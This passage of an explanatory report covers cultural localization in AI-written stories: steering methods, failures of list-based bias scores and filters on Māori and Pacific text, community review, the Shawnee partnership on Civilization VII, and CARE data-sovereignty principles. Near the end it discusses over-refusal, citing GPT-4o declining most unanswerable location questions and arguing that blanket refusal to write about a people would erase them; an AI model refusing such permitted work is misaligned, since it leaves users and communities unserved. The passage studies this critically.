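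| United States | 0.339 | 0.286 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

Steered texts were more varied for all five countries. They were less stereotyped for every country except France and more faithful for every country except Turkey, but several of these differences were smaller than the margins of error.

Steering was also less dependable on questions with a right answer, such as which of two names a user in Turkey was more likely to have. The model chose the local answer 91% of the time with the sentence, 70% with steering and 56% with neither. The stories may have stayed varied because steering pushed the model less strongly towards Turkey.

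*YaPO* (2026), however, found that steering vectors made by subtracting averages consistently made open-ended answers worse, probably because applying the same vector at every step suppresses differences in style and culturally specific details. Vectors that the researchers adjusted through training did better.

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* uses a more selective method. A second network splits the model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. One responds to olives and olive oil and is active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The researchers found the features that best distinguished 22 countries, then strengthened the chosen country's features while the model wrote.

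Two AI judges compared the steered texts with texts from prompts that said "I am from" and the country's name. For Gemma 2 9B, the judges rated the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and the prompted text in 24%, with the rest tied. They rated the steered text's cultural content as rarer in 53% of comparisons and the prompted text's in 17%. Steering won 19 of 25 comparisons for Thailand but only five of 25 for Egypt, where it worked better when combined with the "I am from" sentence.

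These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The researchers set the steering strength for each country at the lowest level that made steered texts score higher than prompted ones, so some of the advantage comes from how they chose that level. No people rated the texts, and GPT-4.1 wrote about half of the statements that defined the 22 cultures. Rewarding rarity is also odd, because an obscure dish can be as irrelevant to a plot as a famous one. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* warns that too much steering could produce caricatures.

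None of the 22 labels refers to an Indigenous people. The method would work with any label for which there is enough text, but a "Samoan" feature learned from travel writing would presumably make the model's output more like travel writing. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so users of a closed chatbot can't try it.

### Review by the people portrayed

How well an automatic check works depends on how it defines an insult. Yogarajan and colleagues, including the Māori computer scientist Te Taka Keegan, had 12 models, all now old, complete sentences such as "The Māori person was thought of as". They scored the 576 results with a widely used bias measure that counts words from fixed lists.

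The bias score was zero for all but two sentences. It was zero even for one model's description of a Pacific person as "a savage, a cannibal, a person who was not civilised". One of the two sentences scored as biased called a Māori person *tangata whenua*, "people of the land", an ordinary Māori term for the Indigenous people of a place.

A separate safety filter did flag the cannibal, but it passed a sentence that called White people "the most intelligent of all the races". In a smaller set of 101 sentences, human annotators judged 41 to be negative. The filter flagged one of the 101, which described a White New Zealander as racist and homophobic.

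The lists came mostly from research on the United States and Europe. Yogarajan and colleagues recommend that New Zealand draw up its own in consultation with the communities concerned, although they would prefer methods that need no lists. Lists also work better for hostile language than for flattering language, and none would flag old Tavita, because the wording is all polite.

Readers from the group being described can catch these patterns, but checking takes time. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* notes that teachers often lack the time and training to check AI-generated material, and that a tool meant to save them work can create more of it. The paper therefore proposes making a community responsible for checking, with a say in who does it and what happens afterwards, rather than leaving it to whichever teacher spots the mistake.

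Reviewers also need the power to change or stop a project. They lack that power when a developer asks for their comments after the launch and may ignore them.

### Tecumseh in *Civilization VII*

The game studio Firaxis had to learn this while making its *Civilization* series, in which players lead a historical people and compete with others for land and power. Brewer and O'Brien reported for the Associated Press that Firaxis dropped a planned Pueblo leader in 2010 after tribal leaders objected. For *Civilization VII*, the studio wanted to include Tecumseh, the Shawnee leader who united several Native nations against US expansion in the early nineteenth century.

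Academics told the *Civilization* studio that nobody would ever approve. Andrew Johnson, an anthropologist who works there as a historian, suggested asking Shawnee leaders directly what they thought and how the game could help them. Johnson told reporters that appearing in the game is not a reward, because the company profits from using a people's image.

Chief Ben Barnes of the Shawnee Tribe, who had grown up playing the studio's games, agreed to a partnership. Over the following months, the designers asked what a Shawnee university or library of the future would look like, and the partners created Shawnee words for futuristic things. A Shawnee actor voiced Tecumseh. The studio and its publisher committed hundreds of thousands of dollars to programmes and buildings that the tribe badly needed for teaching its language. By comparison, Tonga and colleagues paid the people who judged their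 cultural material the local minimum wage.

A model asked for a Shawnee building would probably base it on past buildings, whereas the partnership had to imagine one that doesn't exist yet. Barnes said the studio had asked questions about the language "we never would have thought to ask".

A plot can still be wrong when its details have been approved. After Firaxis added a Cree leader to its game in 2018, a prominent Cree leader in Canada complained that the game spread a myth that First Nations shared the colonial value of conquering other peoples. This is an objection to templated localization, with the game's rules as the template. The same objection could apply to Tecumseh in the new game, which Barnes had not yet played when he praised the partnership.

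In the game *Never Alone*, a community also helped to decide the rules. Hoffmann and Paschke (2025) describe in *Designing Anthrogames* how its makers worked with the Cook Inlet Tribal Council and Iñupiaq elders and storytellers. The player has to switch between a girl and a fox because neither can finish the journey alone, which builds the Iñupiaq value of interdependence into the rules.

### Indigenous data sovereignty

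The principle of data sovereignty, discussed earlier with the Trobriand game, covers a people's recordings, stories and language. *IKTRACE* (2026), which presents a tool for finding Indigenous knowledge in academic papers, reports that its Inuit partners extend the principle to include the right to control how others position their communities in writing. On this view, the people in a story have a right to review it, so developers are obliged to ask them.

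The best-known guidelines are the CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019:

- **Collective benefit:** the people should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they decide who may use it and for what.
- **Responsibility:** those who use it must show how they support the people's self-determination.
- **Ethics:** the people's rights and wellbeing come first at every stage.

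The CARE principles are meant to balance an earlier set, FAIR, which encourages researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. A chant that a visitor recorded in 1920 may be out of copyright, and putting it online would fit FAIR. Under CARE, a developer would still have to ask the people the chant came from, who might say no.

*Lighting The Way For Those Not Here* (2026) describes what such control involves in research on missing and murdered Indigenous people. It calls on researchers to consult tribal nations, leave the community in charge of stored data and guarantee the community lasting access to it. It also proposes a system that lets tribal governments approve, deny and audit each request for their data. An archive of stories could use the same system.

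Retrieval is a good choice over fine-tuning for material that a people may want back, because once an archivist deletes a story from the collection, the model no longer receives it. Removing a story from a trained model is far harder, since the story's influence is spread across millions of parameters.

### What the remedies cost

Developers could avoid many complaints by removing every cultural marker, but the stories could then come from anywhere, which is what an AmaXhosa reader disliked about one of the diabetes stories. Sina, for example, would be a woman on an island with a damaged boat. Many readers would also assume the characters had whatever background those readers treat as the default. Several writers who tried *Fabula* without specifying a background found that their characters came out White.

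A model could also decline to write about a people at all. Veselovsky and colleagues found that GPT-4o refused 64% of questions about which of two cities the user probably lived in when the prompt gave no country. Refusing is sensible for a question that can't be answered, but a model that refused every request for a Samoan story would leave Samoans out altogether. The Pueblo case is different because the Pueblo leaders made the decision themselves.

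Human writers face the same choice. One expert whom Mirowski and colleagues interviewed felt "very hesitant" to write a play because its dialect could either work or cause offence. This caution is reasonable in one writer, but if every writer and every model avoided the dialect, it would no longer be heard on stage.

Consultation is limited because no adviser can speak for a whole people. The Shawnee Tribe, for example, is one of three federally recognised Shawnee tribes. In New Zealand, many Māori *iwi* (tribes) begin the new year when the star cluster Matariki (the Pleiades) reappears before dawn in midwinter. Others look for the star Puanga (Rigel) because it is easier to see from where they live. Yogarajan and colleagues explain that Māori custom accepts such regional differences, so neither practice is a mistake. A developer with one adviser would probably teach a model only one of them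 as "the Māori new year", but a prompt that names the iwi gives the model a chance to describe the right one.
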